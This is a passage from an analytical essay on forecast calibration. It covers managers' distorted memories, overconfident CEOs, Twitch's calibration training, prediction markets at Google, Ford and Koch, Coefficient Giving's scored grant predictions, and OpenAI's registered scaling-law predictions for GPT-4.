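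These managers misremembered what had happened, even though the company had given them the result in writing, whereas the students in Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment misremembered their own predictions. A forecaster who makes either mistake will learn the wrong lesson from comparing the prediction with the result.

### Could the managers have been reasoning correctly?

High hopes can be reasonable if managers know something that their past rankings don't show, for example that a large office is about to open next door. Huffman and colleagues tested this by building a model of a manager who learns correctly from her results. They assumed five levels of ability and estimated from past tournaments how often a manager at each level finishes in each fifth. For each manager, the model starts with equal odds on the five levels, revises them by Bayes' rule after every result, and calculates her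 most likely finish. Of the real managers, 45% predicted a better finish than the model's and 26% a worse one. Under the model, two years of results should correct even someone who starts the job with a very inflated view of herself.

The researchers then added private information to the model, in whatever form would best match the managers' predictions. This hardly improved the match, and 43% of the predictions were still too high and 25% too low. If managers reason correctly, private information can make many of them slightly more optimistic or a few of them much more optimistic, but it can't make many of them optimistic enough to outweigh a long public record.

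A third version of the model used remembered results instead of real ones, distorted as often and as much as the memories in the survey. The researchers' measure of the distance between the model and the managers' predictions was 210 for the basic version, 200 for the version with private information, and 135 for the version with distorted memory. A distance of 135 was small enough to be due to chance, but only narrowly. The distorted-memory version had an advantage because the researchers could assign each manager the type of memory that best fitted her prediction. But it still came closer than the others when they gave every manager the worst-fitting type.

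The results also rule out some simpler explanations. Managers weren't just predicting their most common past result, because 43% predicted a better one and only 25% a worse one. They also weren't ticking the top box on the form out of laziness, since only 11% chose it when they used the same form to predict their performance on a math task.

The study doesn't establish that flattering memories cause hopeful predictions. A manager's wish to think well of herself might cause both. The company could test this by showing half of its managers their old rankings just before they predict. If memory is the cause, that half should make more realistic predictions.

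### Chief executives who miss their own forecasts

Poor memory is less likely to be a problem for the heads of listed companies, since investors can look up both their earnings forecasts and the results. *Making the same mistake all over again* (Chen, Crossland and Luo, 2015) examined whether companies' forecasts became more accurate after an error, and found less improvement at companies with overconfident chief executives.

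*Can Your Firm Afford an Overconfident CEO?*, an article by Chen in INSEAD Knowledge, describes a study of more than 300 chief executives over 15 years. The researchers measured overconfidence by how the press portrayed the executives, whether they kept stock options they could have cashed in at a profit, and their recent success. These measures are indirect, since none compares how sure an executive was with how often she was right. An executive may keep her options because the board expects her to, and a growing industry can make almost anyone look successful.

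The difference between overconfident and other executives was larger for forecasts made long before the end of the financial year. Chen sees this as a sign that overconfident executives take credit for their successes and blame outside events for their failures, since a longer period contains more events to blame. But early forecasts are also harder, so any difference between executives can be larger. The less overconfident executives were more likely to stop publishing forecasts after a large error, and it is unclear how the missing forecasts affect the comparison.

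A related study, *Biased interpretation of performance feedback* (Schumacher, Keck and Tang, 2020), found a similar resistance to feedback in how companies take risks. Among 847 American manufacturers, those with overconfident chief executives changed their risk-taking less after either good or bad results. However, the two studies used some of the same indirect measures, so they could have the same faults.

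Distorted memory, too little adjustment and shifted blame can all keep a forecaster overconfident, but they need different remedies. A manager who misremembers her rank should have the old rankings in front of her when she predicts. A CFO who remembers last year's miss but thinks it was a freak event needs to see how often the market has moved that far since 1950. An executive who blames outside events could, when she makes a forecast, list the events that would excuse a miss. She would probably find that her range should already allow for many of them, because an 80% range is supposed to cover most of what can go wrong.

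### Does confidence pay?

These remedies depend on executives wanting to be well calibrated, but a company may reward them for sounding sure. A chief executive who predicts earnings of $1.10 a share sounds more authoritative than one who predicts between 90 cents and $1.30, though she is much more likely to be wrong. *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (Banerjee, Dai and colleagues, 2014) found that overconfident senior executives, as measured by their stock options, were more likely to become chief executive. Overconfident chief executives also publish more earnings forecasts, and more optimistic and precise ones, according to *CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting* (2016).

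Overconfidence may still be good for the company. Knowledge at Wharton describes the argument that it can offset a chief executive's excessive fear of risk and bring investment closer to the right level. Overconfidence might also make people work harder, because a store manager who believes she can reach the top fifth, where the bonuses rise fastest, has more reason to try.

Huffman and colleagues found that the hopeful store managers performed no better or worse than the others. If confidence helped in that way, they should have performed better. The hopeful managers did employ fewer assistant managers and give their staff less discretion. With a couple of hundred managers, the study could have missed a small benefit or harm.

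The evidence on chief executives is more favorable. Banerjee and colleagues report that mature, low-risk companies gained value after promoting overconfident executives. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* reports that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on how American companies are run, overconfident chief executives cut investment and risk, and their companies performed better. Companies that already met the rules before the Act showed no such change, which suggests that confidence is most useful when somebody else can restrain it.

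A stock-option measure probably reflects executives' hopes for their company's shares more than overly narrow forecast ranges, so these studies don't show that bad calibration helps companies. An executive can be bold and still state the odds honestly. She might back a project with a 40% chance of success because the payoff would be enormous. If she tells her finance department that the chance is 90%, it will set aside too little money for failure.

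But an executive may help her career more by overstating the odds of success than by stating them accurately. Giving her an accuracy score won't change that unless the people who decide on promotions also look at it.

### Quick answers at Twitch

Executives can't learn much from decisions they rarely make. As Knowledge at Wharton points out, a chief executive may handle only a few acquisitions in her tenure. A company can instead let people practice on questions whose answers they can check immediately.

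In *How Organizations Can Learn To Make Better Predictions*, Hernandez (2017) describes a training program he developed at Twitch, Amazon's video-streaming company. Employees gave ranges they were 80% confident contained past company figures, such as the average number of viewers or the share who watched on phones, and then saw the actual figures. The practice was anonymous, so nobody had to be embarrassed by an early mistake. More than 200 people took the training, and 96% said they would recommend it to a colleague.

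Hernandez gives no accuracy scores from before and after the training, so his account doesn't show that fast feedback made anyone better calibrated. Employees might recommend the course because it taught them useful facts about the business. Even if their ranges for viewer numbers improved, the skill might not carry over to project deadlines.

Hernandez also considers an employee overconfident if fewer than four of five correct answers fall inside her ranges, and too cautious if all five do. But a perfectly calibrated employee would get exactly four only 41% of the time. The rule would misclassify her as overconfident 26% of the time and as too cautious 33%. Hernandez does put employees through several rounds, and he cites the consultant Douglas Hubbard's estimate that people need about seventy questions to become calibrated.

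Twitch also used forecasts on real projects. In *Flash Forecasting*, Hernandez (2016) describes asking project leaders what success would look like, then lowering the target until they would be surprised to miss it. By then they were usually 60% to 80% confident of reaching it. The leaders wrote down their reasons and later compared their forecasts with the results.

Hernandez wanted Twitch to build a feature that would let offline streamers automatically show other people's broadcasts. He was 70% confident that 15% of the site's leading streamers would be using it within eight weeks. An engineer put the chance at 75%, the head of partnerships at 70%, and a more cautious executive at 50%. More than half of the leading streamers eventually used it. The feature succeeded, but this is little evidence of the forecasters' calibration, especially since Hernandez chose the example afterwards.

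The clearest benefit he describes came before anyone knew the result. An employee promised to finish a project that quarter, and the manager asked how surprised the employee would be if it were late. The employee admitted they wouldn't be very surprised, because another project had priority and similar work had taken a full month before. They settled on the end of June, which the employee was 80% sure of meeting. Twitch could have tested its training by counting how many of the deadlines set at 80% confidence its staff met.

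## Prediction markets inside Google and Ford

A company can also collect forecasts from many employees by letting them bet on how its plans will turn out. Google, Ford and a third company ran prediction markets whose prices were mostly well calibrated and at least as accurate as forecasts by the companies' own experts. Google's prices tended to overstate the chances of outcomes that were good for Google, especially when employees bet on whether projects would finish on time. But executives made little use of the forecasts, and managers at several other companies shut down or restricted markets whose prices pointed to trouble.

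### How a bet becomes a probability

Google's employees could bet on how many users Gmail would have by the end of a quarter. For each question like this, the organizers divided the possible results into ranges, usually five, and issued a contract for each range. The contract for the correct range paid one Gooble, a unit of play money, and the others paid nothing (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*).

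As in the intelligence agencies' market, a contract's price serves as a probability, so a price of 0.30 Goobles implies a 30% chance that the result will fall in the contract's range. An employee who thinks the chance is 40% can expect to gain 0.10 Goobles on each contract she buys. Buying pushes the price up, and employees who think the chance is below 30% push it down by selling.

She could also bet against a range by paying one Gooble for a set of all five contracts and selling the ones she thought were overpriced. When other traders' bids for the five added up to 1.05 Goobles, she could sell the set for a guaranteed profit of 0.05 Goobles. One employee wrote a program that exploited many such opportunities, and it took part in about half of all trades.

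In a small market, a trader may find nobody to trade with. Ford and the third company therefore used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. It followed a rule devised by the economist Robin Hanson. For a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, the price is:

price = e^(q/b) / (1 + e^(q/b))

Here q is the number of "yes" contracts traders have bought minus the number they have sold, and b sets how much trading it takes to move the price. If b is 100, net purchases of 50 contracts raise the price from 50% to 62%.

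### What the three companies traded

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) calls the third company "Firm X". The 2013 draft identifies it as Koch Industries, a privately owned conglomerate that refines oil and makes chemicals and building materials. That draft also gives the details in the table.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
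| Main questions | Company goals, outside news, fun topics | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Economic figures, commodity prices, politics |
| Who could trade | All employees | Marketing, engineering and design staff | 58 chosen employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Rewards | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Lottery for several $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |

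Google's markets covered more than 60% of its company-wide quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. At Ford, some employees bet on how many F-150 trucks the company would sell in a given week, and others on whether a focus group would like a proposed feature at a stated price. Ford later said it had decided against an in-car vacuum cleaner and a bicycle carrier because of the trading. The manager who started Koch's market wanted better forecasts. He also thought his colleagues were overconfident and hoped trading would teach them to think in probabilities.

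### Better than the experts?

At Google and Koch, events happened about as often as the market prices implied. Ford's sales market was also generally well calibrated. In Ford's features market, prices were much too high for ideas that divided employees, though the data cover only the market's first two weeks.

Ford has long employed experts to forecast sales, which gave its prediction market a strong benchmark. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared each official forecast with the market's forecast from just before it, when most traders had no access to the official figures. The market's average squared error was 25% lower, so its typical error was about 14% smaller. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur about one time in ten (p = 0.104). The 78 forecasts covered only six car models over 13 weeks, and anything that depressed car sales in general would probably have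 affected all six.

The Ford experts still had information that the market's forecast did not reflect. In the combination that best predicted sales, the market's forecast had a weight of 0.67 and the experts' forecast had a weight of 0.38. Ford would probably have done better by using both than by replacing its experts with the market.

The evidence that the market did better is statistically stronger at Google and Koch than at Ford, but the forecasts it was compared with were weaker. Google asked an expert, such as the Gmail product manager, to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges, and the researchers treated the middle of those ranges as the expert's forecast. The market's squared error was 27% lower than the expert's. Similar comparisons at Koch showed improvements of 8% and 9%. The experts at these two companies may have put less effort into setting the ranges than Ford's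 experts put into an official forecast.

### Measuring Google's optimism

In Google markets with two possible outcomes, the one better for the company traded at an average of 46%. Cowgill and colleagues found that buyers lost an average of 26 points on these trades, so the good outcome happened only about 20% of the time, weighting each market by its trading volume. This optimism bias was mostly about things employees controlled. In the later analysis, contracts on finishing a project on time were overpriced by about 24 points, while those on demand for Google's products showed no clear bias. Prices on outside news leaned slightly towards outcomes that were bad for Google.

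The 24-point estimate comes from only 38 markets, so a run of bad luck could make reasonable traders look too hopeful. But Google was not unlucky overall during the study. Its share price more than tripled, with most of the rise in 2005, when the bias was largest.

Google's traders were also somewhat overconfident. In markets with five ranges, the middle range traded at 30%, but the outcome fell in it only about 18% of the time, close to the 20% intended by the person who set the ranges. Traders were too sure that nothing unusual would happen, a milder form of the mistake that made American finance chiefs' stock-market ranges too narrow. Favorites of all kinds were also overpriced. A contract trading at 50% in a five-way market was typically about 7 points too high.

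Because Google knew who had made each trade, the researchers could see which employees were optimistic. Recently hired employees bet optimistically more often than their colleagues. Most had come straight from university, and some may have mistaken goals for forecasts, since Google advised teams to set targets they would meet only 65% of the time. Friends of people working on a project also bet optimistically on it. Project members seemed to do the same, but the estimate for them is too imprecise to be sure.

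Some of these employees may have been trying to make their projects look good to management, which would have cost them only play money. But the bias also followed Google's share price, which strategy does not easily explain. After the shares rose by 2% in a day, optimistic outcomes were priced 3 to 4 points higher than usual, and the effect was gone a day later. The researchers attribute this effect to mood. They think strategy, inexperience and sincere overconfidence all contributed to the overall bias.

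Better traders corrected much of the optimistic bias. People with good past returns tended to bet against the optimistic outcomes, and they kept making money. More experienced traders were also more willing to sell and to bet against expensive favorites. The researchers' trend estimate shows the best outcomes overpriced by about 21 points in April 2005, with the bias gone by September 2007.

Google's market prices could have improved without its employees becoming realistic. Only about a third of the people who traded in one quarter traded again in the next, and those who had lost money were more likely to stop. The employees who left the market may have remained as optimistic as ever, so the prices became a worse measure of the staff's optimism as they became more accurate. A company that wants to measure its own bias should look at who is buying as well as at the price.

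A company that runs a prediction market will learn mostly about employees who like to bet. Google's traders were more likely than other staff to be programmers and to belong to email lists about investing or poker. They also influenced one another. Employees who sat close together tended to hold similar positions, but only after they had become neighbors, so the opinions of the 1,465 traders were not all independent.

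A market on its own goals can still give a company a dated record of what employees expected. Huffman and colleagues had to visit store managers' meetings to get such a record. If Google's project managers knew that on-time contracts priced at 46% came true far less often, they could plan for later launches and check whether the gap between prices and outcomes was closing.

### One forecast that changed a plan

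Google displayed the market's prices on the front page of its internal website. For six straight quarters, the company had set a goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project and missed it. Traders had bet heavily against the goal. At a company-wide meeting, an executive joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". He then said that managers had looked into the problem and changed their plans for the team and the kind of candidate they wanted. They made the hire in the next quarter.

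The traders had been right about the failures, and their pessimism may have pushed managers to look for the cause, but this is only one case. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to choose at random which goals would have a market, to test whether markets help companies reach their goals. They dropped the idea because Google had too few suitable goals for the test to detect any effect of a plausible size.

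### Two markets at Google

Google employees built the first market, Prophit, in the time the company gave them for side projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that it wound down because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it. Schwarz and Taylor (2021), in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud*, say that it ran from 2005 to 2007, but a summary of *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024) says that Google abandoned it in 2011. Google also wanted to open Prophit to the public, but the legal and political difficulties of online gambling prevented it.

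In 2020, when the pandemic had made planning difficult, Dan Schwarz and other Google employees launched a second market, Gleangen. Employees could enter a probability range for an event and how confident they were, and the software converted these into offers to buy and sell. They could also propose questions, which moderators edited so that the outcomes would be clear. Successful forecasters earned badges, places on a leaderboard and the right to make larger bets.

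By December 2021, more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions. Schwarz and Taylor describe the forecasts on the first 200 probability questions as "fairly accurate", but they published a graph without the underlying numbers. The writer of Astral Codex Ten could not tell from the graph whether the market was overconfident or underconfident.

Gleangen reached more employees than Prophit had, but the Google staff who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to it. Employees seemed to use it most to predict when they would have to return to the office. In *Are prediction markets good for anything* (Asterisk, 2026), Schwarz still calls it Google's current internal market, so it apparently kept running after he left.

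### Why companies don't rely on them

Thin trading is a poor explanation for the optimism bias. Koch had 57 traders and an average of nine trades per question, yet its prices were the best calibrated of the three companies'. At Google, the bias was negligible in a market's first few trades and reached about 16 points between the 101st and 200th trades. However, Koch's employees bet on outside events such as commodity prices, and they had less reason to be hopeful about those than about their own projects.

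There is more direct evidence of managers' discomfort. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market closed or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known disaster. Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010) describes a video game company whose employees forecast worse the more senior they were. The company used software from a startup called Crowdcast, whose chief executive said that many of his customers wanted to remain anonymous because such results might damage their management's credibility.

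But senior managers in the four cases may have had motives besides embarrassment. They may already have known about the problems and not wanted to spread the news, or may have feared that employees with realistic expectations would work less hard. At a listed company, a market price that predicts the failure of an important product could be inside information, which employees could use to trade the company's shares illegally.

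Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, said that the questions the company most wanted to ask, such as whether an acquisition would go through, were too sensitive because anyone who saw the market price would become an insider. Google also excluded advertising revenue and other goals closely tied to its share price from its market. Hanson (2007) argues in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* that insider-trading rules may discourage companies from experimenting with such markets. Koch had no publicly traded shares, and its market ran for nearly five years, but one company's experience can't show that this was why its market lasted.

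The legal problem helps explain why executives had so little use for the forecasts. A company that removes the most sensitive questions also removes many questions about the decisions executives care about most. Few people then had a reason to save Prophit when its founders left, much as happened with the intelligence agencies' market when its funding ended. At Google, the missing questions and the lack of supporters seem a better explanation than hostile managers, since executives had allowed the odds on the front page and at least one had acted on them.

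Schwarz also thinks the main shortage is of people who want forecasts, rather than people willing to make them. He points out that Metaculus, where he used to work, has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts with little effect on institutions. He expects people to get their forecasts instead from chatbots that can also explain them and answer questions, though he has a commercial interest in this because he now runs an AI forecasting company.

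The boom in public betting has not obviously changed this. By 2026, people were trading billions of dollars a month on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, but employers were more worried about leaks than interested in the forecasts. Parisi, in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* (2026), reports allegations that employees of Google and the accounting firm KPMG had used inside information to profit on such sites. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley added rules on betting to their staff handbooks. In November 2026, Meta's employees were testing an app for betting points on news and trivia, according to TechSpot's *Meta employees are now testing Zuckerberg's prediction-market app*, but the app was a possible product for the public, and the reported questions were about things like who would win a television quiz.

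In an online discussion of his 2024 article, Schwarz recommended that companies forecast their competitors' progress instead of their own, because this avoids almost all the trouble with managers. Following this advice would probably make a market easier to keep open. But a company can't learn from such a market that its employees are too optimistic about finishing its own projects on time.

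## Coefficient Giving's scoring of its own grant predictions

Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research, asks its staff to forecast how their own grants will turn out and later score those forecasts. In 2022, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it published a review of 743 scored predictions. They were fairly well calibrated, with some overconfidence, but only slightly more accurate than answering 50% to every question. It does not appear to have published another review since, or any example of a score that changed a grant decision.

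### From the write-up to the dashboard

Staff who recommend a grant write an internal case for it. The form they use has an optional table for predictions, with columns for probability, event, deadline, score and comments (Prieto, 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*). The form includes a suggestion that staff look through what they have written for hopes and worries they could turn into predictions.

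Prieto included a sample table of predictions in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), his slides for a workshop at the Global Priorities Institute, a research center in Oxford. One line gave a 40% chance that the institute would run a workshop on forecasting existential risk by 1 July 2022. Prieto had already scored it "True" because he was speaking at that workshop.

After Coefficient Giving approves a grant, staff copy the grant investigator's predictions into a database. If the grant comes up for renewal, the investigator scores the predictions while reviewing how the first grant went. Otherwise, Coefficient Giving asks her to score them after their deadlines. The scores go into two charts, one for the investigator and one for her team, showing how often predictions at each confidence level have come true.

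Suppose an investigator made ten predictions at about 40%, including the one about the workshop, and four came true. Her chart would show a success rate of 40%, matching her predictions, with a line from 20% to 65% marking the 90% credible interval. If all success rates seemed equally likely beforehand, there is a 90% chance that her true rate lies within that interval.

The funder started recording forecasts in early 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*. Muehlhauser (2016) wrote in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that it at first encouraged predictions "without putting much effort into ensuring their later measurability". In 2022, 57 predictions still had no deadline, so nobody could score them as false.

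### What the 2022 review found

By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, and 1,345 of them were ready to score. Staff had marked 743 of those as true or false and 115 as "not assessed", and the other 487 were overdue.

| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
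| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Each band includes its upper end, so a prediction of exactly 80% belongs to the 70–80% band. Staff favored round numbers, along with 25% and 75%, so many predictions in that band were probably at 75% or 80%. This makes the band's 69% success rate a little worse than it looks.

Prieto judged the staff reasonably well calibrated except above 90%, and possibly between 70% and 80%. He advised people who feel almost certain to give a lower number. Only eight predictions were above 90%, and five of them came true. If each had really had a 95% chance, five or fewer would come true only about once in 170 tries, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But eight predictions are too few to show how large the problem is, especially if some concerned the same grant.

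The rest of the table gives better evidence of mild overconfidence. When Open Philanthropy posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader, Charles Dillon, pointed out that the predictions in each of the two lowest and three highest bands were too certain. Prieto agreed and fitted a straight line to the ten success rates. Perfect calibration would give a slope of 1, and overconfidence would give a lower slope. His 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1. His fit gave the band with eight predictions as much weight as the band with 151. Weighting every prediction equally, and placing each at the middle of its band, gives a slope of about 0.84, which also suggests mild overconfidence.

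The overall Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Calibration error contributed only 0.004, and chance alone would produce about half of that. The predictions were weaker on discrimination, which is how well they separated events that happened from those that didn't. Discrimination offset about 15% of the variance in outcomes, compared with three-quarters for the Canadian intelligence unit. Roughly a quarter of the funder's predictions were on the wrong side of 50%, compared with 6% of the Canadian unit's. Prieto notes that untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored 0.21, though they answered different questions and could revise their forecasts.

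Longer-range predictions were about as accurate as the others. About half of all predictions covered two years or less, and 13% covered four years or more. Prieto suspects that staff avoid long-range questions that seem hopeless to predict. He notes that accuracy fell as the time range grew in the Good Judgment Project, where the organizers set the questions, but rose on PredictionBook, a website where users write their own. The funder had been recording forecasts for only six years, so the finding is only weak evidence about forecasts that cover decades.

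### Choosing grants with weak discrimination

Good calibration helps a funder budget for many grants at once, because the funder can predict roughly how many will reach their milestones. But to choose between two grants, the funder needs discrimination, which is the ability to assign higher probabilities to grants that will reach their milestones than to grants that won't.

Predictions between 50% and 80% did little to distinguish grants that would succeed from those that would not. Success rates rose only from 64% in the lowest of three bands to 69% in the highest, so a committee that preferred a grant because its milestone was rated 80% instead of 60% would have gained little. With about a hundred predictions in each band, however, the real difference could be as large as 18 points. More extreme predictions were more useful. Those above 70% came true 73% of the time, and those at 30% or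 below came true 22% of the time.

Prieto reports Muehlhauser's explanation that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, whereas discrimination requires research into the subject. Staff made most of their predictions in seconds or minutes. Prieto was unsure whether spending more time on each one would be worth it, given investigators' other work. Investigators could instead spend the extra time on the one or two predictions that would change their minds about a grant.

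The choice of questions may also have lowered the scores. A forum reader suggested that staff might choose to predict the things they are most unsure about, and Prieto thought this possible. About half of the predicted events happened, so the overall rate gave little help in predicting any one of them. If staff did choose this way, they may understand their grants better than their scores indicate.

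Even perfect forecasts wouldn't show which grants to make, because, as Prieto points out in the slides, an event's probability is unrelated to its importance. The funder's predictions included a 20% chance that researchers would run a trial in which volunteers are deliberately infected to test a COVID-19 vaccine, and a 60% chance that a grantee would hire certain staff on schedule. A funder might reasonably care more about the trial, even though it was less likely. The Brier score weights both predictions equally, and Prieto worried that staff would therefore give important predictions no more thought than trivial ones.

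### Grading one's own predictions

The grant investigator who makes a prediction usually also scores it, because investigators are the funder's main contact with grantees. Open Philanthropy says they call grantees informally about every six months, and much of what they learn may never reach anyone else. Prieto warns that investigators may choose easy events to predict or resolve ambiguous cases in their own favor, perhaps without realizing it. If they wrongly marked even five predictions in the 70–80% band as true, the real success rate there was 64%, not 69%.

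Investigators can also influence some of the outcomes they predict. The review's examples include an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew a grant and a 75% chance that an expert the funder trusted would think a grantee's work "very good". An investigator who predicts a renewal may later help decide on it, and is unlikely to be neutral.

Outside scorers would be difficult to use because, according to Prieto's slides, much of the information is confidential, the predictions are hard to understand without knowing the grant, and grantees might resent a stranger's demands for evidence. The funder could avoid most of these problems by asking a second staff member to score a random sample from the same notes. The Canadian unit had two outside experts score the same 50 forecasts to see how often they agreed. The review reports no such check, so the size of any bias from self-scoring is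 unknown.

The 743 scored predictions are not a random sample either. They exclude 487 overdue predictions, many of which belonged to active grants whose investigators would not score them until the grants came up for renewal. If those grants were going unusually well, leaving them out made the staff look too optimistic. But investigators may also have put off scoring grants that were going badly, which would have had the opposite effect. Staff left another 115 predictions unassessed because they were too vague, would have taken too long to check, or depended on a condition or a grant that never came about.

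Prieto looked at the results before forming any hypotheses, and he describes the analysis as "narrative speculations". This matters most for his account of the time horizons, which he devised to explain a surprising result and has not tested on new predictions.

### Do high probabilities help sell a grant?

An investigator makes her predictions in the same document that asks her colleagues to approve the grant. Benjamin Stewart, another forum reader, suggested that someone trying to sell an idea might give it a more than 90% chance of success, and that this could explain the overconfidence in the highest-probability predictions. Prieto replied that he wasn't sure how forecasts affected grant decisions and would defer to the people who make those decisions, but he believed they treated predictions as only one piece of evidence.

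That reply doesn't rule out the problem, since an investigator may inflate a number even if it has little influence. But the data limit how common this could have been. Only 2% of the predictions were about bad outcomes, so overselling grants should have made the stated probabilities too high overall. Given the bands they fell into, the average stated probability was at most 55%, and 51% of the predictions came true. Good outcomes that staff considered unlikely also happened more often than they expected. The errors therefore look like overconfidence rather than optimism bias, unless generous scoring concealed the optimism. Some investigators may still have oversold their grants, and with eight predictions above 90%, two or three such cases could produce the result in that range.

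### Did the scores change anything?

The funder completed the first four steps of the feedback loop for hundreds of predictions. There is much less evidence that staff changed anything in response. Prieto said the funder showed investigators their charts, hoping the charts would be useful to them. According to his slides, predictions did not seem to be getting more accurate, and some staff saw little value in writing them because they had so little connection to decisions.

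Slow feedback could explain the lack of improvement. An investigator who predicts an event two years away may have made dozens of other predictions before she learns the result. Prieto also feared that pressure to improve would backfire. He cited Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to do well on it. Staff who write and score their own questions could improve their scores by choosing easier ones.

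In 2022, the funder was testing whether people other than the investigators could suggest predictions, which would make it harder to choose only easy ones. Prieto said it was too early to judge the results, and that investigators had little time to explain their grants to whoever wrote the questions. He also wondered whether they should make fewer predictions about single grants and more about broad strategy.

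GiveWell, a charity evaluator with which the funder once shared its forecasting work, did a similar exercise. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports on 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 that GiveWell made between 2021 and 2023. They showed the same mild overconfidence, with unlikely events happening more often than predicted and likely ones less often. GiveWell considered its score less important than what it learned from checking the forecasts. Its staff had predicted the results of analyses that they had not finished by the deadline, and both they and their grantees were often too optimistic about timelines, which a grantmaker can address by allowing more time. GiveWell planned to train its researchers and repeat the review every year.

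### Since 2022

The funder continued its internal forecasting after the review. Tereick (2024), who had joined to lead its forecasting work, wrote that his team ran the internal system as well as making grants. He said the internal work would be "less public" than the grantmaking, though the team would occasionally publish findings like those of 2022. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving still listed him as responsible for the internal system.

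That month Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, according to its *Request for Proposals*. The fund paid for other organizations' forecasting projects, so its closure doesn't mean that Coefficient Giving's staff stopped scoring their own predictions. After the fund closed in March, its web page still said that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers often make probabilistic predictions about their grants.

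Coefficient Giving has since published some comparisons of results with expectations, but they don't measure calibration. In a 2026 update on its grants for effective giving and careers, it reported that most grantees in one funding round were meeting or exceeding its "original forecasts". It gave no probabilities, and a staff member said in the comments that the funder does not publish its assessments of individual grantees.

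No separate results for AI safety grants appear to be public. The 2022 review found that three-quarters of the funder's focus areas had Brier scores better than 0.25, but it didn't name them, so AI safety could be in either group. One early forecast is public, for a $5.6 million grant the funder made in 2016 to start an AI safety research center at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016) gave a 50% chance that the center would be spending at least $2 million a year two years later and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant for almost $12 million but does not appear to have published whether the forecast came true. The renewal doesn't show that it did, because a center could impress its funder while spending less than $2 million a year.

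When the funder reviewed its predictions in 2022, 1,448 had not yet reached their deadlines. About three-quarters of all its predictions were for less than three years ahead, so most of those deadlines should have passed by December 2026. If staff have kept scoring them, the funder should now have enough results to check whether events it rated above 90% likely still happen less often than predicted, and whether its long-range predictions are still as accurate as its short-range ones.

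## OpenAI's registered predictions for GPT-4 and what followed

When OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it published two predictions it had made about the model before training ended. Both were close to the actual results. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions about more abilities before future large training runs, but it does not appear to have published any since. In the summer of 2026, it delayed work on a new model, Astra, after a few days of tests suggested Astra might have reached the highest danger level on OpenAI's scale for hacking ability.

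### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

The first prediction was of GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If it assigned probability p to the correct one, its loss there is −log p, which is 0 if the model was certain and correct and grows as p shrinks. Loss is therefore a score for probability forecasts, much like the Brier score. OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on its own computer code, which was not in the training data.

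Loss tends to fall in a regular way as developers use more compute (calculation) in training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this formula:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. If a were 0.4, b were −0.1, c were 0.8, and GPT-4's compute were 1 unit, GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.20, and a model with a ten-thousandth of its compute would have a loss of 1.80. OpenAI estimated the real constants from models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made its prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any partial results, and reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

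The second prediction was for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. This time the smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the formula was:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α × C⁻ᵏ

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, E_P is the average over a set of problems P, and α and k are positive constants. If α is 0.5 and k is 0.2, the geometric mean of the pass rates rises from 14% for a model trained with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to 61% for GPT-4.

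OpenAI registered the HumanEval predictions before training ended, using only information it had before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI plotted, was very accurate, and OpenAI wrote that most of the others were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

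This was a real test, because the predictions could have turned out wrong. But OpenAI published no ranges around them, so nobody can tell whether it was overconfident. An error of 2%, for example, would suggest overconfidence if the forecasters had expected to be within 0.1%, but not if they had expected to be within 5%. OpenAI also published the predictions only alongside the results, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation because the company kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret.

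### Why loss is easier to predict than danger

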